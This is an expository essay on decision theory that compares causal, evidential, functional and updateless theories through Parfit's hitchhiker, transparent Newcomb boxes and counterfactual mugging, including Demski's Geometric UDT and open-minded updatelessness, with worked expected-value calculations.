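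The equivalence also depends on what the driver can detect. A driver who can only detect lies would rescue a hitchhiker who sincerely intends to pay but then changes her mind in the city. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by assuming that the hitchhiker is smart enough to know what she will do on arrival, so she can promise honestly only if she will pay.

### Why EDT and CDT both keep the $1,000

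Under CDT, the hitchhiker keeps her money because paying cannot affect a rescue that has already happened. A follower of CDT takes both transparent boxes for the same reason.

Under EDT, the agent's choice is no longer evidence about the box once she has seen the million, because she is certain the money is there whichever act she considers. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, the same values as under CDT. In *Newcomb University*, Elga (2020) traces this observation about EDT to Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper.

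Followers of both theories can work this out in advance. In the desert they cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver nearly always leaves them there. In the transparent boxes problem, they nearly always find the large box empty.

Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that framing explains the difference. The story of the boxes draws attention to the money left behind, while the story of the hitchhiker draws attention to dying in the desert, and refusing to pay would betray someone who saved your life. They conclude that we should put little trust in intuitions that are so sensitive to framing.

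But the moral difference may be a good reason for answering differently. If cheating her rescuer would bother the hitchhiker more than losing $1,000, the payoffs in the table are wrong for her, and CDT recommends paying. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) makes a similar point about blackmail and the twin prisoner's dilemma. Someone designing an agent to do well in such cases could give her pride or concern for others and still have her follow CDT. Schwarz says this agent would still take both transparent boxes, but he thinks situations like that practically never arise.

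The critic who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog avoids this complication in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) with a case in which there is nobody to betray. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes a sleeper only if it expects her to cut off her own leg thirty years later, painfully and for no benefit. Waking is very good for her. Once the thirty years have passed, FDT recommends that she cut off the leg, which the blogger finds crazy because she is already certain that she is awake. But she loses a leg, whereas the hitchhiker loses only $1,000. Some of the horror surely comes from the larger loss, so the transparent boxes are a cleaner test.

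### How FDT uses what the agent sees

A follower of EDT or CDT who sees a full box updates her beliefs and then compares her possible acts. Fiona, who follows FDT, uses the observation to identify which output of her decision function she is now choosing. Her model has one variable for the function's output when she sees a full box and another for its output when she sees an empty one. The prediction depends on the "full" variable, so that variable also determines what she sees and therefore which of the two outputs controls her act.

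When Fiona sees the million, she sets the "full" variable to each possible output and works out what follows. Let *q* be the probability that she would two-box on seeing an empty box, and suppose the predictor is 99% accurate.

- **If she outputs one-boxing:** with probability 0.99 the predictor is right, the box is full, and she gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 it is wrong and the box is empty, so she gets $1,000 with probability *q*.
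- **If she outputs two-boxing:** with probability 0.99 the predictor is right and the box is empty, so she gets $1,000 with probability *q*. With probability 0.01 it is wrong, the box is full, and she gets $1,001,000.

The expected values are therefore:

U(one-box on full) = 990,000 + 10*q*

U(two-box on full) = 10,010 + 990*q*

Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00". The right value of *q* is 1, because this predictor doesn't reward anyone for leaving $1,000 beside an empty box. One-boxing is then worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000, so Fiona leaves the small box. With *q* at 1, one-boxing is worth more whenever the predictor's accuracy is above about 0.50025.

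The hitchhiker should pay, by the same method. If the driver is wrong 1% of the time about payers and non-payers alike, a hitchhiker who would pay loses $10,990 on average and one who would refuse loses $990,000. The difference is $979,010, the same as with the boxes.

Fiona is sure that the million is in front of her, but when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that she would probably have seen an empty box. A two-boxer will object that she is averaging over cases she already knows are not hers. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they are tempted to take both boxes, but reply that 99 out of 100 agents who would give in to that temptation never see the million.

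Fiona can still act on evidence. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, considers an agent who thought she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus until she tasted both and found she prefers hummus. He objects that judging her choice by her prior would favour avocado. The researcher Abram Demski replied in a comment on the post that the best policy by her prior is to eat whichever she turns out to like, so she should choose hummus. Using new information is usually part of the best policy, but the transparent boxes are an exception, because an agent who would take the extra $1,000 after seeing the million will probably never see the million.

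### Binding oneself and deciding

If followers of CDT and EDT learn in advance that they will face the transparent boxes, and can bind themselves before the predictor makes its forecast, they will bind themselves to leave the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. The predictor responds to what an agent will do, whether or not she has bound herself. Binding also takes foresight and can cost money, so an agent is better off if she can simply act as she would have bound herself to act.

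Two-boxers agree that the agent should bind herself but deny that she should leave the $1,000 if she hasn't. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022) explains how both can be true. It uses "binding" in the sense Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne introduced in 2004. An agent who binds herself turns her future self into an automaton that carries out her plan, so she makes no decision when the boxes arrive. A rational agent might therefore end up one-boxing, but on Schwarz's view she could not rationally decide to one-box. He has some sympathy for the claim that ideally rational agents need this capacity to bind themselves, which would also help them make credible threats and assurances.

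Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) shows how hard it can be to get the benefit of binding yourself without being bound. A billionaire offers a man $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, the man intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money would reach his account in the morning, and he would then be free not to drink. Kavka argued that a rational person could not win the prize, because he would know that he would have no reason to drink when the time came, and nobody can intend to do what he knows he will not do. Gauthier thought that a rational person could form the intention and should then drink, because changing his mind would be incompatible with his commitment.

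The hitchhiker has the same difficulty making an honest promise. The transparent boxes are stricter because the predictor forecasts the act, not just the intention. If the man in Kavka's story somehow forms the intention and then changes his mind at breakfast, he keeps the million and avoids the illness. An agent who will change her mind when she sees the money will probably find the large box empty. She therefore needs a reason that will still persuade her once she has seen the money, or a mechanism that makes reasons unnecessary. FDT is meant to supply such a reason, but Schwarz allows only the mechanism.

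Binding herself to take one box helps the agent only if she does it before the forecast, and in the usual story she has no warning. Wolfgang Spohn has suggested that people should bind themselves now, in case they ever face a Newcomb problem. Schwarz found that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class reasoned as evidentialists. Many thought that committing to one box would make the million likely, and accepted that this argument also favoured one-boxing with transparent boxes. The argument is most convincing if the commitment comes before the forecast.

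Schwarz replies that this could just as easily backfire. In his *Newcomb's Revenge*, a demon puts the million in an opaque box only if she predicts that the agent would two-box in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in *Revenge*, so committed one-boxers get $1,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000. If both predictors are always right, being a one-boxer pays only for someone at least slightly more likely to face the original problem than the revenge version.

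Defenders of FDT would call *Revenge* unfair because its payoffs depend on what the agent would do in a different problem. Schwarz sees no relevant difference, since both demons reward a disposition. The definition of a fair problem does separate the two cases, but someone deciding how to bind herself for life has to consider unfair problems too. A better reply, from a commenter on Schwarz's post, is that people often reward others for being trustworthy, while demons who punish one-boxers are rare. Schwarz answered that much of this may depend on simplistic assumptions about what people want, since real people already care about integrity and about one another. In any case, *Revenge* counts only against binding oneself without knowing what lies ahead, so a hitchhiker who knows that the driver is coming still has an excellent reason to bind herself.

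### Paying not to know

Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent about to face the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, just as she would pay not to look inside the opaque box in the original problem. Fiona has no use for a blindfold because, whether or not she looks, she does what it would have been best to commit to doing.

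Elga's short play *Newcomb University* dramatizes this. Professor Evidentia, who follows EDT, is expecting a visitor named Neutra. A week earlier, a device predicted whether Evidentia would give Neutra an electric shock during the visit. It gave Neutra twenty shocks that week if it predicted that Evidentia would not shock her, and none if it predicted that she would. Evidentia wants Neutra to suffer as few shocks as possible, so she prepares to shock her. A shock now would be strong evidence that the twenty never happened. Neutra remembers whether the device shocked her and tries to tell Evidentia, but Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears and shouts.

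Evidentia is being consistent in refusing to listen to Neutra. If she listened, she would see no point in shocking Neutra, whatever Neutra said about the previous week. The device would have predicted this, and Neutra would almost certainly have suffered the twenty shocks. But Neutra is a better-informed friend, like the wife behind the glass-backed boxes, and refusing to listen to her seems as perverse as refusing to listen to the wife.

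This argument does not apply to CDT here, because a follower of CDT takes both boxes whether or not she can see inside them, and so would pay nothing for a blindfold. The argument also has no counterpart in the hitchhiker's case, because the hitchhiker can hardly visit a cash machine in the city without learning that she has been rescued. An evidentialist might say that a blindfold is just another way of binding oneself, so it can be rational to put one on and also rational to take both boxes if it slips. This is consistent, but the evidentialist then concedes that EDT gives an agent good reason to keep evidence from herself, even when it is free and true.

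Elga does not conclude that EDT is wrong. In another scene, a causal theorist keeps giving himself electric shocks, with equally careful reasoning, and Elga thinks the two situations differ only in superficial details. He thinks those details mislead our intuitions in at least one of the situations, and that defenders of either theory need to explain the intuitions they reject.

### Should a theory recommend its own use?

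Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people who follow the correct decision theory should have no reason, by its standards, to stop using it. CDT fails this test because a follower who can rewrite her own decision-making should, by CDT's standards, stop using it in future problems but keep using it in any Newcomb-like problem already under way. If she makes this change today, she will leave the $1,000 when the predictor studies her tomorrow but take it when the predictor studied her yesterday. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Burgess and Joyce accept that such inconsistency over time can be rational. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves would not call a theory the correct account of rational choice if following it means abandoning it as soon as possible.

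They add that everyone, including followers of CDT and EDT, would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, because she would get more of what she wanted. If CDT or EDT were correct, they argue, her parents would have to hide the textbooks that taught it, which would be odd.

MacAskill replies that the theory he would want his daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, for example, he would want her to follow any other theory. He also thinks nobody should try to apply one of these theories all the time, because the calculations would overwhelm a human brain and rules of thumb work better. Utilitarians have long distinguished between a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act is right, and a decision procedure, which people use to choose. A person might do more good by following simple rules than by applying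 the utilitarian criterion to everything, but this would not show that the criterion was false.

His example of the stake also shows that FDT cannot pass an unrestricted version of the test. In such a world, a follower of FDT who could take a pill that made her follow CDT ought to take it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to restrict the test to fair problems. The objection to CDT is still serious within that limit, because Parfit's hitchhiker is a fair problem: the driver cares only whether the hitchhiker will pay, not which theory she follows.

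Yudkowsky and Soares say that the arguments from precommitment and information are persuasive because followers of FDT end up better off. This returns to the dispute over riches, but two-boxers have a better answer when the boxes are transparent. Suppose 500 followers of FDT and 500 followers of CDT face the transparent boxes. On average, the FDT followers win $990,010 each and the CDT followers $11,000. But about 495 of the FDT followers and five of the CDT followers see a full box, and among these people the CDT followers leave with $1,000 more. Schwarz therefore thinks that which theory does better depends on how one measures success. An engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime has to consider which situations the agent will end up in, but a person looking at the million is already in one of those situations.

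### Are acts and policies rivals?

If engineers and choosers are asking different questions, FDT and CDT may not really disagree. MacAskill suggests something similar when he says that Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes evaluate agents, sometimes decision procedures and sometimes acts, and that FDT is best understood as a theory of which procedure to run. CDT and EDT evaluate acts directly, so on this reading it is odd to treat FDT as their competitor.

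MacAskill's alternative is "global" CDT, under which the right act is whichever maximises expected utility, and the same test applies to characters, rules and anything else one might evaluate. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. MacAskill says the same kind of thing about the hitchhiker. Keeping the $1,000 would be the right act, and being someone who pays would be the right disposition.

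Global CDT explains why two-boxers can admire the hitchhiker who pays, but its verdict on her disposition may not last. In the desert, being disposed to pay is causally valuable because it gets her rescued. Once she is in the city, the disposition will cost her $1,000 and can no longer help with the rescue. Unless she expects to need it again, global CDT should then recommend that she get rid of it if she can. The driver would have foreseen this, so the disposition has to be one she cannot easily drop.

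Another way to reconcile the two sides is to keep most of FDT's advice but stop calling it a theory of rational choice. Both sides agree that some commitments are worth making in advance, so an agent might commit now to acting in whatever way it would have been best to have committed herself to. In the city she would then pay out of loyalty to her past self. She could admit that paying is an irrational way to get what she now wants, without having to claim that her choice affects the past.

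For many people this may be easier to accept than FDT, but it has a gap. If the predictor made its forecast last week, a follower of CDT who commits herself today has no reason to include that problem in her commitment, even if it would have been good to commit before the forecast. The gap may matter little in practice, since hardly anyone has a predictor who studied them closely before they thought of making the commitment, but it matters more in principle. If a hitchhiker never made such a commitment and the driver rescued her by mistake, she has no past resolution to keep, but under FDT she should still pay.

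Demski denies that the two sides are answering different questions. In his reply to MacAskill, he says that anyone who states a decision problem should also give a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's "construction". "You see a million dollars in the large box" is only part of the construction. The rest is the predictor's rule, which depends on what the agent would do on seeing the million. Her act on seeing a full box is what her policy prescribes for that observation, so she cannot change the act without changing the policy. Demski would judge a decision theory by how well its followers do across the whole construction, which for the transparent boxes means comparing $990,010 with $11,000.

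A defender of policies can also appeal to what makes someone a single agent, since an agent's many decisions over time normally serve a common purpose. By the earlier figures, a selfish follower of CDT in the desert would pay up to $979,010 for a device that forced her to hand over the money in the city. Once there, she would pay up to $1,000 for a tool to break the device. She wants the same things in both places, but following CDT leads her to work against herself.

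An act theorist can answer that the hitchhiker knows more in the city, and that people often change their plans when they learn something. But in ordinary cases the earlier self is happy for the later one to act on new information. A traveller who plans to walk, for example, wants her later self to take the bus if it rains. The hitchhiker in the desert already knows what she will learn if she is rescued, and she does not want her later self to use it as a reason to keep the money. The act theorist must therefore accept a foreseeable conflict between the earlier and later selves. MacAskill accepts it because he thinks an agent who is certain what each act will bring should always choose the act with the better result.

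A drawback of policy theories is that they need a prior from which to evaluate policies, whereas CDT and EDT need only what the agent believes now (including, for CDT, what she thinks causes what). For the hitchhiker, the prior can be what she believed in the desert, before she knew whether the driver would take her. But someone who first hears of the predictor while looking at the full box had no beliefs about the problem before she knew the outcome, so the theory has to specify which prior she should use.

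## Paying after a lost coin toss: counterfactual mugging and updateless decision theory

The hitchhiker who pays has got out of the desert, and the agent who leaves the small transparent box gets a million dollars. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, described a case in which the agent who pays gets nothing. A predictor she knows to be honest tells her it has just tossed a fair coin. On heads, it would have given her $10,000 if it predicted that she would pay $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, so the predictor now asks for the $100, and she must decide whether to pay.

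Vladimir Nesov posted the case in March 2009 on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky had started the month before, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. He ruled out most of the easy reasons to pay. The agent first hears of the game after the toss, so she could not have committed to paying beforehand. She will never meet the predictor again. She also cannot reason that a parallel self collects the prize, because even if physics has many branching worlds, this coin lands tails in practically all of them.

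| Policy | Heads (probability ½) | Tails (probability ½) | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, only the tails column matters under CDT and EDT, so agents who follow either theory refuse to pay. According to LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory*, these agents would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if someone had asked them before the toss.

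This conflict arises even if the predictor is barely better than chance. If it predicts payers and refusers correctly with probability r each, the policy of paying has an expected value of 5,000r − 50 before the toss, and refusing has an expected value of 5,000(1 − r). Paying is therefore better whenever r is above 0.505.

Like one-boxers, payers end up richer on average, but the comparison favors them less clearly than it favors one-boxers. Half of all payers lose $100 and get nothing for it, while no refuser loses anything.

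### How updateless decision theory works

In August 2009 Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, published *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which describes what people later called updateless decision theory. Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision program, which receives all its memories and sensory data as a string of symbols and returns its decision as another string. He treated the world as a program too, which runs the decision program at various points. The agent works out how the world would run if her program returned each possible output for the input she has received. She includes the effects of a predictor's model of her, since it must give the same answer as the original.

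Dai wrote the mugging as a few lines of code with one run for each side of the coin. (His heads and tails are swapped here to match Nesov's.) In the tails run, the agent's program receives a request for $100, and the code subtracts the money if the program pays. In the heads run, the predictor works out what the program would do if asked and adds $10,000 if it would pay. The program's single output therefore determines what happens in both runs. The agent gives each run a weight of one half and keeps those weights after she learns that the coin landed tails, so she pays.

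Like Fiona, an updateless agent can still act on what she observes. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent has to state the probability that the next ball drawn will be red. A scoring rule rewards her for accuracy. Her best policy is always to state the share of red balls among those left, so after drawing one red ball she says 4/9. An agent who updates in the usual way gives the same answer, but Dai's agent reaches it without changing the probabilities she used to judge her policies.

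The 2009 version chose the best output for one input at a time. In February 2010 Dai revised it to choose a whole policy at once, which matters in coordination problems. Suppose two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, must each say A or B, and win a prize only if their answers differ. Nothing about the number 1 by itself favours A over B. An agent who compares complete policies can adopt "A if I am number 1, B if I am number 2", as long as both copies settle on the same policy when several are equally good.

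McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, stated the revised theory in a formula:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a policy, E is a possible history of the world, and U(E) is the utility of that history. M(f, E) is the probability, judged from the prior, that E would happen if the agent followed f. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest score, and when she receives an observation X, she does what f* prescribes for X. In the mugging, the two rows of the table are the two policies, and f* is "pay if asked". McAllister notes that an agent who remembers f* never has to calculate an expected utility again.

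UDT thus combines choosing policies with not updating, but an agent could do either alone. If she chose policies using her current beliefs, she would refuse the mugger, because she already knows the coin landed tails and paying would lose her $100. If she didn't update but chose each act separately, as in Dai's 2009 version of UDT, she would pay the mugger but might fail to coordinate with her copy.

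FDT also doesn't update on the coin toss, so Fiona pays too. She chooses her function's output for the input "the predictor asks me for $100" by averaging the payoffs over heads and tails. The published formula for FDT selects an act, but Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects a policy, which is very close to UDT. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai calls FDT a "variant of UDT".

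### The case for paying

Like the hitchhiker in the desert, a follower of CDT who heard about the game before the toss would want to commit herself to paying. Nesov mentions a contract under which she loses $1,000 if she refuses the predictor, and she should be willing to pay up to $4,950 for that contract. Defenders of UDT conclude that she should pay the predictor even without a contract, because that is what she would have wanted before the toss.

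Paying can also be seen as insurance between possible selves. A householder whose house does not burn down has no reason to regret her premium. In the mugging, the self who sees tails gives up $100 so that the self who sees heads can have $10,000, and under her prior the agent could turn out to be either. The comparison is awkward because the agent is asked to pay after she knows the coin landed tails, which is like owing a premium after learning that there was no fire.

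One of Nesov's readers offered a more everyday example. A company is selling $100 lottery tickets with a $10,000 prize. Only two tickets remain, and one of them must win. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. The ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it, and another reader agreed that you would owe him the money. Others objected that Bob is a friend whose goodwill is worth keeping, and that he had not made your winnings depend on whether you would repay him. Gratitude and friendship probably explain most of why people feel they should repay Bob, and neither applies to the predictor.

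A symmetric version of the mugging makes a stronger case for paying. The predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, and gives the agent $10,000 if she would also have paid had it landed the other way. Agents who would pay either way gain $9,900, while those who would refuse either way gain nothing. CDT still recommends refusing, because the prize depends on what the agent would have done on the other side of the coin, and paying now has no causal effect on that.

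But an agent could pay in the symmetric version without caring what happens in the branch that didn't occur. If she expects to reason the same way on heads and tails, paying on heads is good evidence that she would have paid on tails, so EDT also recommends paying. The evidence is weaker if the two cases differ more, for example if the predictor asks for $200 on tails. The symmetric version therefore counts against CDT more clearly than it supports paying in Nesov's original.

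### The case for refusing

An agent who refuses to pay can say that she knows the coin landed tails. Real insurance moves money between people who exist, so the premiums of a householder who has no fire help one whose house burned down. Here, nobody receives anything in return for the $100. If the agent cares only about what actually happens, the prize she would have won on heads should matter no more to her than a fictional one.

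A payer can reply that before the toss the agent also cared only about the actual world, yet she wanted to overrule her later self, who knows more about which world is actual. The refuser accepts this conflict, as MacAskill does in the hitchhiker's case. Before the toss, there was a chance that being a payer would earn real money, but after tails it can only lose money. Neither side has an argument that the other must accept, because they disagree about whether rationality requires consistency over time.

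One of Nesov's readers imagined that the predictor, after tails, asks the agent to murder fifteen people. UDT sets no limit on what she should give up, provided she values the prize she missed highly enough. One reader thought that anyone who seems to face such a demand should suspect she has gone insane before believing it is real. Another called that a dodge and asked what she should do if she is sane. A follower of UDT can refuse if her values rule out murder whatever the prize, but her refusal then comes from those values rather than from UDT.

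Another reader invented a rival being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the mugger. Let p be the prior probability that the agent meets this being, and 1 − p the probability that she meets the mugger. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950(1 − p) and one of refusing $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.331. An agent who updates sets p to zero once she meets the mugger, while a follower of UDT has to keep the p in her prior. She may reasonably think the rival much less likely than the mugger, but her choice still depends on the probability she gave to meeting it beforehand.

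### Which prior counts?

The LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (July 2009) asked where the 0.5 in Nesov's calculation comes from. His agent learns about the toss and its result in the same conversation, so she never assigned this coin toss a probability of one half. Anyone who applies UDT to the story has to supply that probability, usually by imagining that the agent has heard the rules but not the result.

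It is hard to say what a real person's prior would be. A newborn has no beliefs about coins, and many of a five-year-old's beliefs are unreasonable. An adult's beliefs just before the predictor speaks are far better informed, and she pays if she uses those. If she uses her beliefs from a few seconds later, she gives heads a probability of zero and refuses. The earlier her prior, the more she will sacrifice for possibilities she has since ruled out.

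Paying is the better policy whenever the prior probability of heads exceeds 1/101, just under 1%, so a poor prior can cost an agent money. Suppose the predictor says only that it tossed a coin, and the agent's prior gives equal chances to a fair coin and one with tails on both sides. Heads has a prior probability of one quarter, so the policy of paying is worth 0.25 × $10,000 − 0.75 × $100 = $2,425. The agent then examines the coin and finds two tails. If she compares only the policies of paying and refusing, UDT requires her to pay even though this coin could never have landed heads. She can avoid paying if both her policy and the predictor's rule distinguish the two coins, since she can then commit to paying only when the coin is fair. But if the predictor rewards only those who would pay whichever coin they found, she must pay.

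When people update, shared evidence tends to bring their opinions together, so it often matters little if they start with different ones. An updateless agent's starting opinions, however, always affect what she does. One defence of relying on them is that an agent has nothing better to trust than her own prior, and another is that philosophers may eventually work out which priors are reasonable. Until they do, two followers of UDT with the same values and evidence can disagree about whether to pay, and the theory does not determine which of them is right.

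### A digit of pi in place of the coin

LessWrong writers were discussing a logical version of the mugging by September 2009. Suppose the predictor looks up the millionth digit of pi instead of tossing a coin. It would have paid $10,000 if the digit had been even, but the digit is odd, so it asks for $100. An agent who has never calculated the digit might give even and odd a probability of one half each, in which case the policy of paying would again be worth $4,950.

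Unlike the coin, which could have landed heads, the digit could not have been even, so the agent would be paying for a benefit in a counterpossible case, one that contradicts arithmetic. She could also have discovered this by calculation alone. To apply UDT here, she needs a prior that gives some probability to a mathematical falsehood and an account of what would follow if it were true. Dai's 2009 post assigned this work to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which he left unspecified, and he called logical uncertainty an open problem.

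The agent also has to decide how much logic to set aside. If she ignored all her knowledge of logic and arithmetic, she could not work out that 4,950 is more than zero, or that the predictor's model must give the same answer as her own program. But if she ignores nothing, she still knows the digit and refuses to pay. She therefore needs a starting point where she knows enough mathematics to compare the policies but does not know the digit. A computer built with a million digits of pi in its memory might have no such starting point, in which case it would refuse, while a person who had to calculate the digit by hand would pay.

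One compromise is to ignore the result of a coin toss but update on logical facts. An agent who does this pays in the original mugging and refuses in the version with pi. But before she calculated the digit, she would have been willing to pay up to $4,950 for a contract that forced her to pay the mugger. Her choices are therefore inconsistent over time when they depend on logical facts, and avoiding such inconsistency was a main reason for following UDT.

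Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on making agents updateless about logic, reported in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that a fully satisfactory version did not look likely. Dai has also said it is unclear how to make the most obvious approach work.

### When the demand never stops

Demski described a harder version of the mugging in 2024. The agent pays, and a week later the predictor comes back. It says that it is using the same toss, will return every week forever, and would have paid her $10,000 each week if the coin had landed heads. By her prior, the second payment is as good a bargain as the first. UDT tells her to pay every time, which costs $5,200 a year. By the hundredth visit, she has paid $10,000 because of a toss whose result she has known for about two years.

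A committed payer can say that this is the original mugging with larger stakes, and Demski later conceded that the example appeals mainly to people who already share his worry. His "Lizard World" argument is more troubling. Suppose an agent's prior gives some probability to living in a world ruled by lizards, who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. The reward depends on what she would do on Earth as well as what she does in the lizard world. She finds herself on Earth, where no lizards rule, and meets the mugger.

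Let L be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the reward there. By her prior, paying the mugger on Earth is worth $4,950(1 − L) and refusing is worth L × R. If L is one in a thousand, she should refuse whenever R is more than about $4.9 million. No amount of evidence that she lives on Earth changes this, because under UDT she never lowers L. Agents who update can also start with outlandish hypotheses, but they can disregard Lizard World once they see that they are elsewhere.

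This creates a conflict between UDT and learning. An agent that must learn about an unfamiliar world needs a broad prior, which gives real weight to many possibilities, including many strange worlds like the lizards'. Critics have replied that other imaginary worlds would reward the opposite behaviour and might cancel out the lizards' influence. Demski accepts that he at first exaggerated the problem, but he doubts that everything would cancel. A good enough prior would avoid the problem, but it would have to rule out Lizard World before the agent had observed anything.

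### Open-minded updatelessness

In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin had already proposed a limited remedy for agents who discover possibilities that had never occurred to them. They worried that early AI systems might race to make binding commitments before others do, while important possibilities were missing from their priors. A closed-minded agent ignores such discoveries and keeps to her plan. An open-minded agent works out what probability she should have given the new possibility at the outset, then follows the best policy still available to her by that revised prior.

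Their example is a game of Chicken between two drivers, Alice and a predictor who moves first. Each can dare or swerve. Alice's utility is 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that she will always dare, so she plans to always dare. Then he dares, and she considers for the first time that he may be crazy and would dare whatever she did.

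If c is the prior probability that the other driver is crazy, always daring is worth −10c to Alice and swerving when he dares is worth −1. She should therefore swerve if c is above 0.1. If an open-minded Alice decides that c should have been one half, she swerves, while a closed-minded Alice dares and risks a crash. Neither treats the other driver's daring as evidence that he is crazy, since the open-minded Alice has only added a possibility to her prior.

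This gives a plausible answer for someone who first hears of a mugger after the toss. The mugger is a new possibility, so she asks what probability she should have assigned to heads had she thought of this game earlier. The answer is one half, so she pays. She would also keep paying every week, since seeing tails only tells her which of two known possibilities came true. Lizard World also remains if it was in her prior from the start.

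Others can exploit an open-minded agent. A normal predictor who knows how Alice thinks can dare on purpose, so that the idea of a crazy driver occurs to her and she swerves. She then gets −1 against a driver who would have swerved for a closed-minded Alice. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always avoid this exploitation and also always be optimal by the revised prior. They prefer optimality, and they leave open how the agent should set the revised prior and treat logical discoveries.

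Demski's 2024 defence went further by treating the choice of a prior as something to learn about. Suppose people building a highly capable AI have narrowed their own prior down to two candidates, and acting on the wrong one would be disastrous. They cannot tell which is theirs, but the AI could find out. They would surely want it to do so and act on the result, instead of compromising between the two candidates for ever.

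Demski also considered a rule under which the agent's prior lags behind her current beliefs. She might, for example, always judge policies by what she believed a year ago. She would pay a mugger who came straight after the toss, but she would stop paying the weekly mugger after a year and would eventually disregard the lizards. But she would lose some consistency over time, since at the start she would want to bind herself to go on paying. Demski offered the rule as an illustration and did not claim that rationality requires it.

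He also questioned how much consistency UDT itself guarantees. In 2024 he knew of no "tiling" theorem for it, meaning a proof that an agent who follows the theory would choose to keep following it when free to rewrite herself. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies this kind of self-modification formally. One difficulty is that an agent's choice may be correlated with different things than the same choice made by a much more capable successor. A human programmer's decisions probably resemble those of other humans, while her machine's may resemble those of other machines, so she might not want the machine to rely on its own correlations.

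LessWrong's topic page on *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, still describes the aim broadly, as allowing some changes in probabilities "without fully updating on evidence". It leaves the main question, which changes to allow, to particular proposals.

### Geometric UDT

Demski made one such proposal in November 2025, in *Geometric UDT*. In his example, an AI has to learn whether humans value rainbows or puppies. The two possibilities have equal prior probability, and the AI will know which is true within seconds of being switched on. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value them. Puppies are harder to produce, so a world full of them is worth 90 if humans value puppies.

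If each hypothesis gives value only to what happens in its own world, the best policy is to make whatever humans turn out to want. This is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95, against 50 for making rainbows regardless, so UDT gives the same result as updating. The trouble begins with what Demski calls "nosy neighbors", hypotheses that also give value to what the AI would do in the other world:

| Policy | Value if humans want rainbows | Value if humans want puppies | Expected value by the prior |
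|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what humans want | 100 | 90 | 95 |

UDT now recommends making rainbows in both worlds. The AI could know for certain that humans want puppies and still make none.

Demski proposes choosing a policy as if the hypotheses were bargaining. He takes the policy of an agent who updates as the default and calculates how much each alternative would gain over it under each hypothesis. The AI chooses the policy with the largest product of gains, which is the Nash bargaining solution. Policies that do worse than the default under any hypothesis have to be excluded because, as a reader pointed out, the product of two losses is positive. In the table, the default is to make what humans want. Any change that does better under one hypothesis does worse under the other, so the AI keeps to the default and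 makes puppies for people who want puppies.

Demski's 2024 essay uses a similar calculation to suggest when an agent might stop paying a mugger. She has $500, the predictor will come five times, and she chooses the number of payments that maximises the product of her final wealth on heads and on tails. Paying twice leaves her with $20,500 on heads and $300 on tails, a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives $30,500 × $200, or 6.1 million, and paying once gives 4.2 million. She therefore pays twice and then refuses, because each further $100 matters more to the self on tails as her money runs out. The example takes having nothing as the default, so its rule is not exactly that of Geometric UDT.

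With refusal as the default, Geometric UDT can fail to recommend paying, the verdict that made people want UDT. In a single mugging, paying gains $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails, and whether the agent pays depends on how she divides her prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the loss under tails is enough to rule out paying. If "the coin is fair" is a single hypothesis, paying has an expected gain of $4,950 under it, so she pays. In the symmetric mugging, paying gains $9,900 under both heads and tails, so she pays however she divides her prior.

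A reader also objected that making rainbows everywhere is the right choice in Demski's example. If both hypotheses care about both worlds equally, it hardly matters which world is real, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that the AI's builders have definite values, not a mix of half rainbows and half puppies, but do not know which values they have. He said his method is better by their true values, whatever those are. This claim is too strong, because in the table people who value rainbows get 200 from ordinary UDT and only 100 from his method. His method does guarantee that nobody does worse than they would with an AI that updates, but it does so by accepting a lower expected value by the original prior.

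The guarantee also becomes useless if the hypotheses are too strongly opposed. If whatever is good under one hypothesis is equally bad under another, no policy can produce gains under both, so the product of gains is never above zero, even when gains are possible under all the other hypotheses. Demski suggests that the AI might bargain only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes the right one.

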